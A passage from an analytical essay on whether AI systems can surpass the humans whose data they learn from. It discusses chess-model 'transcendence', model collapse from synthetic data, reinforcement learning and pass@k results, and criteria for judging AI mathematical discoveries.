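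It is less clear whether the same would happen with today's models, and Grace gives reasons why general AI might differ. Chess programs gained 30 to 60 Elo points each time their hardware doubled, while she very roughly estimates a gain of about 300 points for a doubling in human brain size. To gain the 2,100 points between a beginner and the best player, a program would need 35 to 70 doublings at the chess programs' rate but only seven at the brain's rate. If general AI improves more like a brain than like a chess program, it could cross the human range much faster.

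A reader commented under Grace's article that the gap between a beginner and a grandmaster comes partly from general ability and partly from years of practice. If most of it comes from practice, the human range in general ability could be narrow, as Yudkowsky thinks, even though the range in chess is wide. The decades that chess programs took to cross the human range may therefore be weak evidence of how long language models will take to cross it in general ability.

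The comparison is weaker still for machines that learn from human data. The chess programs chose moves largely by searching ahead and could win with moves no person could have found, so human skill didn't limit them. Their steady improvement is therefore strong evidence that human level isn't a barrier for machines in general, but very little evidence about machines that learn by imitating people. Those machines might instead improve quickly while they absorb what experts have written, then more slowly once they have to go on without it.

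Of these cases, ImageNet is the most like a modern model, because its programs learned from pictures that people had labelled. Progress was also by far the fastest there, which fits the idea that human examples speed up the approach to human level. But ImageNet is one narrow task, and the three years cover only the progress up to a trained person's level. They don't show what happens once a model has nothing more to learn from the people who supplied its examples.

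## Whether a model can outperform the people it learned from

In tests, some models trained only to predict human-made data, without reinforcement learning, do better than every person whose work they trained on. This contradicts the argument from human data, which assumes that a model can't outperform the people it imitates. Whether it makes a stall near human level less likely depends on how the models do it, because some of the methods stop producing improvements well short of superintelligence.

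### Predicting text and writing it

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. If a web page lists large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors, the author only had to multiply two primes to produce each entry, but a model that predicts the primes from the product has to factor it. Similarly, a model that predicts exactly which errors a person will make has to know that person very well, but it doesn't have to be equally error-prone, just as an actress playing a fool doesn't have to be one. People also spend hours or days on text that a model must predict with a fixed amount of computation per token.

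Some of the data also records things no person could have done. For example, the web contains many games between chess engines, and a model that reliably predicted the engines' moves would play better than any grandmaster.

These examples refute the claim, used in the argument from human data, that nothing in the training target rewards a model for surpassing the people who wrote its training text. Perfect prediction would take superhuman ability. But rewarding an ability doesn't guarantee that training will produce it. A model that can't factor has to guess each digit of the first prime and incurs a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, per digit. If such digits make up one token in a billion, learning to factor would lower the average loss by about 0.0000000023. Training hardly pushes a model towards such a small gain, and Yudkowsky didn't expect GPT models to manage it.

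Several commenters on the post accepted that prediction has no ceiling at human level but disputed his stronger claim that the models' task is "harder than being an actual human". One replied that people don't perform the task of being human perfectly either, so that task has no ceiling at human level. Another noted that the same is true of practically any task, including calculating digits of pi. Nobody expects a program that calculates pi to become generally intelligent, so the lack of a ceiling proves little by itself.

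Language models passed people years ago at predicting text, the task they are trained on, and are now far ahead, but they haven't gone equally far at the tasks people care about. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, a 2022 paper, describes two experiments on ordinary web text in which people predicted worse than GPT-2-large, a small model even then. GPT-2-large was far below human level at almost everything else. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attribute the models' advantage mainly to memory. In earlier research, the models that predicted text best also matched people's reading speeds best, because people read predictable words faster. Since about 2022 the relationship has reversed. The best models now predict words that readers don't expect, such as the name of the town where Elvis Presley was born,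 or the exact wording of a passage that appeared many pages before. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that a model can predict text better than people and still plan badly.

Ilya Sutskever made a more ambitious argument in a 2023 interview, after Patel suggested that next-token prediction might only ever match human performance. Sutskever replied that you could ask a good enough model what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do, even if no such person exists. He said the model could get that insight from the data of ordinary people, because predicting people well means working out the thoughts and feelings behind what they do. He thought a model that understood those could extrapolate to a better mind than any in its data, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

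One difficulty is that training rewards a model for predicting the text that would follow a prompt. Until November 2026, any web page that promised a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis went on to give a failed one, so a good predictor would have written a failed proof too. Another is that human text mostly records what people have already found out, so even a perfect understanding of the people who wrote it wouldn't reveal the result of an experiment none of them had run. Sutskever's own later view that models generalise much worse than people also counts against the idea, because imagining how a greater mind would think requires very demanding generalisation.

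### Weak chess players and a stronger model

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) produced the result that started most of the research on this question. They trained models on game records from the chess website Lichess, using only games between players below a certain rating. The models learned to predict each record one character at a time, without being given a board or the rules, or rewarded for good moves.

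Exact imitation can't beat the best player in such data. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which every author is equally likely to answer any given question. A model that reproduces the authors' mix of answers then performs at their average, and an average can't be higher than its highest member. The improvement comes from the way the model chooses among its predictions. Developers can set a temperature, τ, which changes the probability p of each option before the model picks one:

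new probability ∝ p^(1/τ)

Suppose a model gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged, a temperature of 0.5 raises the first to 66%, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to over 99%. Near zero, the model almost always plays the move with the highest probability, which amounts to a vote among all the players it learned from.

Voting can be much more accurate than the voters. Suppose three advisers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time and make their errors independently. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

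0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

Three advisers together are right 64.8% of the time, eleven about 75%, and 101 about 98%, although no adviser has learned anything.

The chess models improved in the same way. At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 reached about 1450, and the one trained on players up to 1300 reached about 1500. By the Elo formula, a player with a 450-point advantage should score about 93%. Most of the gain came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often choose reasonable moves and then lose through an occasional blunder that other players wouldn't have made in the same position.

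But the model trained on players rated up to 1500 got no better than 1500. Zhang and colleagues think its data was too uniform. When they compared the moves that different players chose in the same position, they found less variety in the datasets with higher rating limits. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. They had only three datasets, but the arithmetic of voting supports their explanation. If the three advisers all learned from the same bad textbook and always make the same mistakes, their majority is right 60% of the time, the same as one adviser alone. If their mistakes are independent but each gets a trick question right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time. If 70% of authors share one wrong answer, a model at low temperature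 gives that answer almost every time.

Averaging therefore helps most where stalling near human level is least worrying. It can make a model much better than the average person it learned from, but it helps less when those people are experts with the same training, and it works against a discovery that only one person has made. Even the best of these chess models played at an amateur level. Zhang and colleagues write that the effect is not evidence that a model could find solutions beyond those of human experts.

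They also found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers on a reading-comprehension test. This suggests that sharpening also helps outside chess, though the test didn't compare the models with the people who wrote their training text.

### Authors who know different things

A model can also gain from learning from experts in different subjects. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this with a fictional world of people and places. They simulated experts who each knew part of it, had them write about it, and trained language models on the text.

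When the experts' errors were independent, averaging worked even better than in chess. A model that learned from 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts got over 80% of those facts right. The right answer can win without a majority if the wrong answers differ. Suppose 20 experts name the correct city and the other 80 spread their guesses evenly over 40 wrong ones. The correct city then gets 20 votes, and each wrong one gets two.

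If non-experts share a misconception, voting fails, but a model can still do well if experts write more about their own subjects. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of cryptography questions correctly, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60%. If the expert on each subject writes 80% of the text about it, a model that copies the mix exactly scores

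0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

The model beats both people, even at a temperature of 1. This doesn't contradict the proof about exact imitation, which assumed that every author is equally likely to answer any question. If the lawyer and the cryptographer wrote equally often about both subjects, the model would score 60%. Its score would fall to 42% if the non-expert wrote 80% of the text on each subject. In the experiments of Abreu and colleagues, models reached nearly perfect accuracy when individual experts knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they mostly wrote about what they knew.

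This probably explains much of current models' breadth. But it couldn't make a model better than the best expert in each field, because somebody in the data already knew each answer.

Abreu and colleagues then tested a model on questions that no single expert could answer. Suppose one expert knows where a person was born and another knows who the mayor of that town is. Neither can name the mayor of the person's birthplace, but a model that learned from both might. They trained a billion-parameter model on the individual facts, together with 80,000 combined facts that a single expert could have known. It recalled the individual facts almost perfectly but got only 34% right on combinations that no expert knew, compared with 20% for simple statistical shortcuts. Adding varied phrasings of the individual facts raised accuracy to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it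 to over 60%, because each step was then a question that some expert could answer.

A model trained only on what experts wrote can give correct answers that none of them knew, so human knowledge is not a strict ceiling on what a model can do. But these answers combine two known facts, which is the mildest of Boden's three kinds of creativity, and Abreu and colleagues' framework does not cover the discovery of new skills. How far models could get through combination alone depends on how many useful combinations people have missed. Lambert expects many such discoveries but doubts that they will lead to superintelligence.

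Chess can also test how a model handles a kind of situation absent from its training data. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models only on games in which nobody gave check. They then showed these models new games up to the first check and looked at how they ranked the legal replies. The models ranked the player's actual move first in 65% to 68% of games, almost as often as models with full training, which did so in 68% to 71%. What the models had learned about good moves in general from games without checks carried over to positions with one.

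The rule about check didn't carry over nearly as well. In a related experiment, a model could read replies to check, but training never rewarded it for predicting them. It gave 48% of its probability to moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model. When Marosi and Antal restored the reward, the first million tokens moved about a third of the model's probability away from those moves. A new model would have needed more than 100 times as much data to learn the skill.

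The models' general chess ability gave them most of the missing skill that could be inferred from the rest of the game, and a little data taught them much of what couldn't. This counts somewhat against the argument that models will stall wherever examples are scarce, because a model that already knows a field may need few examples to learn something new in it. But people already had the missing skill, and the models never became better at it than models trained on the full data.

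### Models that train on their own output

If a model can outperform the people it learned from, its developer might have it write the training data for the next model. Doing this carelessly causes model collapse, in which each generation is worse than the one before. *Future of AI Models* (Satharasi and Iyengar, 2025) explains, following Shumailov and colleagues (2024), that a model's output contains too much of what is common and too little of what is rare, so the rare cases disappear first.

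Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions an obscure fact, and each model writes 1,000 documents to train its successor. Even if every model reproduces the frequencies in its data perfectly, the chance that none of the 1,000 documents mentions the fact is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Once the fact is missing, no later model can learn it. The chance that it has disappeared is about 73% after five generations and 84% after ten. Real datasets are much larger but also contain much rarer facts.

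In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested whether models must get worse when they are trained on earlier models' output. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new dataset as large as the original to train the next model. When the new stories replaced the old data, each generation predicted real stories worse than the one before. When the researchers kept the original stories and added each new set to them, the models' predictions stayed as good or improved.

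Because keeping all the data also gives later models more to train on, a control experiment used fully synthetic datasets that grew at the same rate. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so extra volume couldn't replace the original data.

They explain the difference with a much simpler case, in which each model fits a linear formula to noisy data. If new data replaces old, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total after n generations is proportional to n. If the data accumulates, the error that generation i adds shrinks as 1/i², because its output is a smaller and smaller share of the whole. The total then has a limit:

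1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

The table sets the first model's error at 1. The middle column covers synthetic datasets that grow but include no original data. In that case, the added error shrinks only as 1/i.

| Generation | New data replaces old | Growing, fully synthetic data | All data kept (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

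One limit of the experiments is that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, which made them more uniform than human writing. In a similar test with pictures of faces, error still rose when the data accumulated, though much more slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites the further problem that accumulating too much synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data. Besides keeping old data, developers can add fresh human data in every round, as *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) also describes.

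Gerstgrasser and colleagues also found that models deteriorated faster when they generated the new data at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1. Lowering the temperature averages out individual blunders, but it also removes rare knowledge. A setting that lets one model outperform the people it learned from can therefore leave its successors with less knowledge to draw on.

### What a checker adds

Avoiding model collapse only stops models from getting worse. Unfiltered output can present a model's knowledge more clearly, but it contains no information about the world that the model didn't already have. To make the next model better, something has to separate good output from bad.

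Suppose a model answers a fraction a of some set of problems correctly, and a checker accepts every correct answer and a fraction e of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is then

a / (a + (1 − a)e)

If the model is right 30% of the time and the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers, about 90% of the accepted answers are correct. A new model that imitated them would be right about 90% of the time on such problems, three times as often as the model that wrote them. If the checker accepts half of the wrong answers, the share of accepted answers that are correct falls to 46%. If the checker accepts all of them, the share is 30%, the same as the original model's.

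Repeating the process may add nothing. If the checker always misses the same kinds of mistake, only those mistakes remain in the new training data. The new model learns to make them, the checker accepts them again, and accuracy stays at 90%. The checker also can't supply answers to problems that the model never solves. To raise accuracy further, developers need a more reliable checker, a model that sometimes solves harder problems, or both.

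A checker could let a model outperform the people it learned from, even if they wrote all of its original data. The limit then depends on what the checker can recognise, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

### Synthetic text in large models

Much less is known about training models as large as the leading systems on synthetic text. The largest language model in the collapse experiments had 125 million parameters, and the largest in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, which tested text derived from existing data, had a billion.

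Models have continued to improve as AI-generated text has spread across the web, so its spread hasn't caused a general collapse. Satharasi and Iyengar cite a 2025 study that found AI-generated material in 74% of new web pages, and an estimate that AI now accounts for 30% to 40% of the text on the active web. Both figures are second-hand, and a page can contain AI-generated material even if a person wrote most of it. We'd expect models to avoid collapse based on the accumulation experiments, since the older human text is still available. Their improvement is weak evidence that synthetic text helps, because developers filter what they collect and have improved their training methods over the same period.

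Satharasi and Iyengar try to estimate when model collapse might begin by measuring how similar English Wikipedia articles are to one another. They find that similarity was already rising before the public had access to large language models. They think older AI tools for translation and editing were probably the cause, so it's hard to tell how much of the later rise comes from chatbots. More similar articles also wouldn't by themselves show that models trained on them were getting worse.

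Genewein and colleagues hope that data from interaction will ease the shortage. Unlike synthetic text, this data combines the model's attempts with results from a simulator or the physical world, so it can contain information that no human author had.

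## Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Most hopes of getting AI far past human ability rest on reinforcement learning, because it rewards a good result even if no person has produced one. Researchers disagree about how much it adds to a language model's abilities. In some experiments it has only made models more reliable at problems they could already solve with enough attempts. In others, models have learned to solve kinds of problems they had failed at thousands of times.

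### Attempt, score, adjust, repeat

In RL, the model attempts a problem several times, picking its tokens partly at random so that the attempts differ. A program or a grader scores the attempts, and training shifts the model towards the better ones. The adjusted model then makes the next set of attempts.

In GRPO, a widely used method for language models, the size of each adjustment depends on

A = (r − r̄) / σ

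where r is the attempt's score, r̄ is the average score in the group and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. If two of eight attempts pass, σ is 0.43, and A is +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. If only one passes, its A is +2.65, so a rare success gets a bigger push than a common one. Every token in an attempt gets the same push, including the pointless ones, and the useful choices stand out only over many attempts.

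The adjusted model writes the next attempts, so its training data improves as the model improves. The score also doesn't depend on what a person would have written. RL therefore has no built-in ceiling at human level, but it can only reward what the model happens to try.

### AlphaGo Zero

The strongest historical evidence that this loop can take a system past the best humans is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program. DeepMind gave it the rules but no human games, and it began by playing random moves against itself. Before each move, it searched about 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by a neural network's estimates of which moves were promising and who was winning. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search favored and the eventual winner. The better network made the next search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

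In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), Silver and colleagues compared AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, with a network of the same design trained on human games. The human-trained network was better at predicting professional players' moves, but AlphaGo Zero played better within 24 hours of training. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

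Go suits this method unusually well. Its rules are exact, so a computer can play millions of realistic games. Every game has a winner, so even random play produces a useful score. The opponent is always about as strong as the program, so the difficulty stays right as the program improves. Searching ahead reliably finds better moves than the network would choose by itself. Mathematics with a proof checker has an equally exact score but no automatic supply of problems of the right difficulty, and choosing a research direction has none of Go's advantages.

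### Successes in many attempts

To find out whether RL gives a language model new abilities, researchers often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over many problems. They make n attempts at each problem, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53.

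Suppose a base model (one that hasn't yet had RL) has a 2% chance per attempt of solving each of ten problems. After RL, it solves seven of them 90% of the time and never solves the other three. Its pass@1 has risen from 2% to 63%, but its pass@k can't exceed 70% however many attempts it gets. The base model overtakes it at 60 attempts and reaches 99% at 256. RL has made the model much more useful, but it can now solve fewer of the problems.

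*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, with RL-trained versions of the same models on mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The RL-trained versions did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem. On one set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead with 128 attempts.

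They also followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training on 2,000 competition problems. The table gives the percentage of problems it solved.

| Training steps | Practice problems, 1 attempt | Practice problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
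| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On a 30-problem mathematics competition, one base model solved 23 problems given many attempts. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. The researchers also read the base models' reasoning behind correct answers to 25 hard problems and found at least one valid solution for 24, so lucky guesses don't explain the base models' success. They concluded that the abilities of RL-trained models "originate from and are bounded by the base model".

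Their explanation is that language allows far more possible sequences than Go, so many that random exploration would almost never produce a valid proof. Pretraining makes success possible by steering the model towards sensible text, but also confines it to familiar kinds of reasoning. Attempts that stray further mostly turn into nonsense and fail, so reinforcement learning discourages them. By contrast, training on worked solutions from a stronger model raised the success rate at every k they tested. The base model could therefore learn new kinds of reasoning but didn't produce them on its own.

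Even if Yue and colleagues are right, a model's limit may be well above its present performance. The base model in the table solved 69% of new problems when given 256 attempts at each, while 450 steps of RL raised its single-attempt score to only 28%. Making existing abilities more reliable can also let a model do something it practically never did before. Suppose a proof needs three ideas, and a model has a 1% chance of hitting on each. It finds the proof once in a million attempts, so it would almost certainly fail a test that allows 256. If RL on easier problems raises each chance to 50%, the model finds the proof one time in eight.

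The training run in the table was also narrow. It used a set of 2,000 problems, with 128 in each step, so the model went through the set about 29 times. By the end it did much better on these problems than on new ones, which suggests it had partly memorised them. This could also be why it solved fewer problems in 256 attempts.

### Problems the base model never solves

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that RL needs more time. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL, a method for prolonged training, extended what a model could do on letter puzzles, where the base model did poorly. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar but modest effect. Restarting a run that had apparently levelled off and training for 2,000 more steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41%. But the paper also examined 29 school-level problems that another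 model had got wrong before RL and right afterwards, and found that that model's base version could solve every one within 64 attempts.

Sun and colleagues designed a clearer test around Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the game and wrote new puzzles, so the answers couldn't have been in any model's pretraining data. On one family of puzzles, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles. If it had a success rate of one in 4,000, it would have had about a 96% chance of at least one success in those 12,800 attempts.

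RL with a pass-or-fail score taught the model nothing, because every attempt failed. The researchers therefore first scored each program on the share of tests it passed, which trained the model to produce an occasional complete solution. Then they switched to the pass-or-fail score. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then jumped to nearly 100%. The trained model solved all the test puzzles.

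The result is strong evidence that RL can teach a procedure that the base model would practically never have used. The base model did give the correct programs some tiny probability, since a language model gives every possible text a probability above zero, but if that counted as already having the ability, no training could ever add one. The method didn't work as well on a harder family of puzzles, where the model passed more of the individual tests but never solved a whole puzzle.

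A few worked solutions from a stronger model can also get learning started. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each model, they picked ten problems that it solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it couldn't solve in 256. They trained the model on a teacher model's solutions to those twenty problems, then used RL on a larger set. After three rounds of this, pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points higher on average than for the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by half a point. This is less encouraging for the most capable models, which have no stronger model to learn from. Their worked solutions would have to come from people, or from the models themselves after much longer thought.

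### New combinations of old skills

RL may also teach a model to combine skills it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using operations on strings of letters. For example, if g repeats a string and f reverses it, then f(g(ab)) is baba. They first taught a model the individual operations without showing it the target combinations. The model then learned during RL to carry out combinations it hadn't seen, and the skill transferred to new settings, as *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes.

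*Composition-RL* (2026) applies the idea to ordinary mathematics by joining two problems so that the answer to one becomes part of the other. After RL on these pairs, a model with 4 billion parameters solved 69% of chains of three problems, compared with 40% after RL on single problems. A model with 30 billion parameters solved 78%, compared with 58%. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies puzzles in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to solve puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on and to use forms of solution that were missing from their training, but they stayed weak at some deeply nested forms.

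*OMEGA* (2025) reports less favourable results. Its models practised separate mathematical skills and often scored above 69% on them, but almost always failed at problems that needed two together. Sun and colleagues had more success with programs that simulate bouncing balls. After practising features such as moving boxes and gravity separately, their model solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined certain features, up from almost none. They think skills are easier to combine in programming because a program can often join two existing pieces of code, while a mathematical solution may need a new idea to connect its parts.

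*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports that training on combined tasks improves the individual skills more reliably than training on individual skills improves performance on combined tasks. This would explain why Composition-RL worked while OMEGA's training mostly didn't. Developers can therefore teach models many combinations of skills, but they have to think of suitable practice problems.

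### New strategies

There is much less evidence that RL leads a language model to invent a new strategy. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) gave a small model arithmetic problems written in unfamiliar symbols. Working forwards suits problems that ask for a result, and working backwards suits those that ask for a starting value. A model that had seen examples of both methods learned through RL which one to use, and got at least 95% right on problems longer than any in its examples. Accuracy levelled off at about 60% for a model that had seen only the forward method, and at about 50% for one that had seen only the backward method. Neither discovered the missing method, although it would have raised their scores a great deal.

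However, the model had only 1.5 billion parameters, was trained for at most 1,000 steps, and was penalised for moving too far from its original behaviour, so it may not have had much chance to discover anything.

Sun and colleagues grouped their bouncing-ball tests based on Boden's kinds of creativity. Their model did well on slightly harder versions of its training problems and fairly well on new combinations. Its score stayed near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively different solution, such as recognising that a special starting position makes the ball repeat its path forever. OMEGA reports the same failure in mathematics.

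In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) worked out which of a model's choices produce the gain from RL. They had a 4-billion-parameter base model write solutions to 120 competition problems, but used the RL-trained version's preferred next token wherever the two models differed. This happened at about 4% of positions, or 250 tokens in a typical response of 6,200. The base model's single-attempt score rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the RL-trained version's 19.3%. Just making the base model begin with the word "Alright" produced about a third of the gain.

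The base model could therefore write nearly all of a good solution once something else made a few decisions for it. But those decisions didn't come simply from making the base model's likeliest choices even likelier. When the researchers did that directly, much as lowering the temperature does, its scores on these problems barely changed.

*Primitives and Paths*, which appeared in November 2026, accepts that reweighting a model's existing solutions can't explain everything RL does. It also cites research by Qin and colleagues in which RL mainly made models better at carrying out plans they already knew, while weak planning put up a "coverage wall" on unfamiliar problems. By late 2026, then, the evidence contradicts the strong claim that RL only sharpens. It still supports a weaker claim, that RL by itself rarely produces new strategies in models of this size. A wall could result from that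 weakness if larger models shared it. But all these models have at most 32 billion parameters and had far less training than the leading systems, so their failure to invent strategies is only modest evidence about the systems that matter most. (Recent discoveries in mathematics are a better test of those.)

### From checkable work to other work

Verifiable rewards are scarce outside mathematics, programming and games, a problem that *SARL* (2026) calls a "bottleneck of verifiability". This scarcity would matter little if training in those three fields also made models better at everything else.

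Training transfers between similar tasks. Yue and colleagues found that 150 steps of training on one set of mathematics problems raised the single-attempt score on another set from 34.5% to 74.4%. Some of this gain may come from learning how to present an answer. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* finds that short training mostly teaches a stable format that brings out knowledge the model already has.

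Transfer can fail even between tasks that look closely related. Before training a model on their main family of Manufactoria puzzles, Sun and colleagues gave it practice on one of two other families of about the same difficulty, both using the same game and programming language. When the practice puzzles involved recognising patterns of colours, as the main family did, the model learned to solve nearly all the main puzzles. When they involved reading the colours as binary numbers, it never got beyond a low success rate on the main puzzles. If transfer depends this much on shared reasoning, practice at programming may do little for a model's ability to choose research directions.

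In the Forethought essay, Davidson also judges that what models learn from RL still generalises to a "fairly limited" extent. Consistent with this, models that do well in checkable mathematics have failed to design useful AI evaluations. But this failure doesn't show that nothing transfers, because they might have been even worse at designing evaluations without RL.

Some habits are more likely to transfer than others. *Primitives and Paths* cites a study by Gandhi and colleagues that links successful RL to the habits of checking one's work, backing out of dead ends, setting intermediate goals and reasoning backwards from the desired result. All of these would also help with writing a legal argument or planning an experiment. But knowing whether an experiment is worth running is a different skill, and a model could check its plan carefully without noticing that the question is uninteresting.

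Developers can also try to make more work checkable. Sun and colleagues suggest scoring answers against a detailed list of criteria, checking each step separately, or using simulations. With a list of criteria, a grader can reward a research plan for including a control group and enough subjects, but can't so easily reward it for addressing an important question unless the grader can already recognise one. This approach should therefore improve routine professional work more than judgement at the frontier of a field.

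### Tests above human level

Genewein and colleagues use the term "evaluation problem" for the difficulty of building tests and graders for work beyond human ability. Many of today's tests depend on something people have already made. Davidson gives the example of Mechanize, a start-up that turns existing software into practice environments. When a model has to rebuild a real program, its developer can compare the result with the original. No original exists when the goal is software better than any that people have written.

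Harder tasks also require more reliable checkers. In the earlier example of a checker that accepts 5% of wrong answers, about 90% of the accepted answers were correct because the model was right 30% of the time. If the model is right only 1% of the time, as it might be on a much harder set of problems, the correct share is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.17

Five out of six rewards then go to wrong answers, and training makes the model better at writing wrong answers that pass. For 90% of rewards to go to correct answers again, the checker would have to accept only about 0.1% of wrong answers, a rate roughly 45 times lower than before.

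Proof checkers already meet that standard, and Go avoids the problem because its rules determine the winner however strong the players are. Software tests are less reliable, since a program can pass every test and still fail in a situation nobody thought to test. For a research programme or an economic policy, the most reliable check is to wait and see whether it works, which can take years.

AI graders might improve along with the models they grade, but somebody would have to confirm that a grader was right about work no person could judge.

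### What further gains cost

Yue and colleagues followed a training run in which each block of 150 steps used about 154,000 attempts. The first block raised the single-attempt score on new problems by 14.9 percentage points, the next by 2.0 and the last by 1.2. The gains probably shrank partly because the run reused the same 2,000 problems, so fresh problems might have kept them larger. After the same number of steps, six popular training algorithms left almost the same gap between the trained model's single-attempt score and the base model's score with 256 attempts.

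Training also takes more compute when problems get harder, because the model learns from a group of attempts only if the group contains both successes and failures. Here is the arithmetic for groups of eight.

| Chance of success per attempt | Groups with both successes and failures | Attempts per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 8 |
| 5% | 34% | 24 |
| 0.5% | 3.9% | 204 |
| 0.05% | 0.4% | 2,000 |

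Once successes are rare, making them ten times rarer means that each useful group takes about ten times as much compute. Developers can avoid most of this increase if they have a series of problems that get gradually harder, so that the model always succeeds fairly often. Partial credit has the same effect, as it did in Manufactoria. Even with partial credit, Sun and colleagues' model made about 346,000 attempts before its success rate rose sharply, and they write that hard problems can need hundreds or even thousands of training steps each.

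Longer tasks increase the compute that RL needs. A pass-or-fail score gives at most one bit of information, whether the attempt took ten seconds or ten hours, while pretraining corrects the model at every token. RL can also make attempts longer. The RL-trained model that Zhang, Lu and colleagues studied wrote about 6,500 tokens per response, twice as many as its base version.

Part of the recent growth in RL can't be repeated. A laboratory that raised RL's share of its training compute from 2% to 50% would expand RL 25-fold without buying any chips. Moving the rest of the compute to RL would then only double it, and further growth would require more total compute. At the fourfold annual growth that Genewein and colleagues report for the largest training runs, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. The later stages of training have already begun to use as much compute as pretraining, so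 the leading laboratories probably can't expand RL much further by raising its share.

These difficulties suggest that progress is more likely to slow than to stop, and better methods could offset them. When Sun and colleagues saved the model's rare successes and reused them in later training, the sudden improvement came earlier. Their experiments also show that it is hard to tell from a flat training curve whether a model has reached its limit. For hundreds of steps, the curves for puzzles the model eventually mastered looked almost the same as the curves for puzzles it never solved.

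## Whether AI systems have found things that were not in their data

In the experiments on reinforcement learning, small models rarely invented new strategies. The leading systems have since attempted problems that nobody had solved. If human data limits what AI systems can do, their results should be either already known or shallow. By November 2026, AI systems had produced far more new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science than we would expect under such a limit, but there is little evidence from other fields.

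### What would count as a discovery

A result is strong evidence against a ceiling if it meets four conditions:

1. It is new to the literature.
2. Experts had tried to find it and failed.
3. It takes more than a search through combinations of known ideas.
4. Somebody other than the developer has checked it, or a reliable program has.

A result can be new to different degrees. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a range from repeating a solution in the training data to combining known techniques in ways that amount to real research. Poor citation makes it hard to place a result on that range. Miller (2026) complained in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* that OpenAI had seriously neglected citations when it announced ten mathematical advances in August.

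An open problem isn't necessarily a hard one, since mathematicians may have ignored it. The third condition is the most difficult to apply, because every proof combines steps that existing rules allow. If a proof has 20 steps, with 100 options at each, there are 10^40 possible sequences, and a computer that tried a trillion a second would need about 3 × 10^20 years to go through them. A system that finds the proof must therefore have some way to tell which steps are promising. But it may have learned this from human proofs, so experts have to read the proof to judge whether it contains a new idea or uses old ones skilfully.

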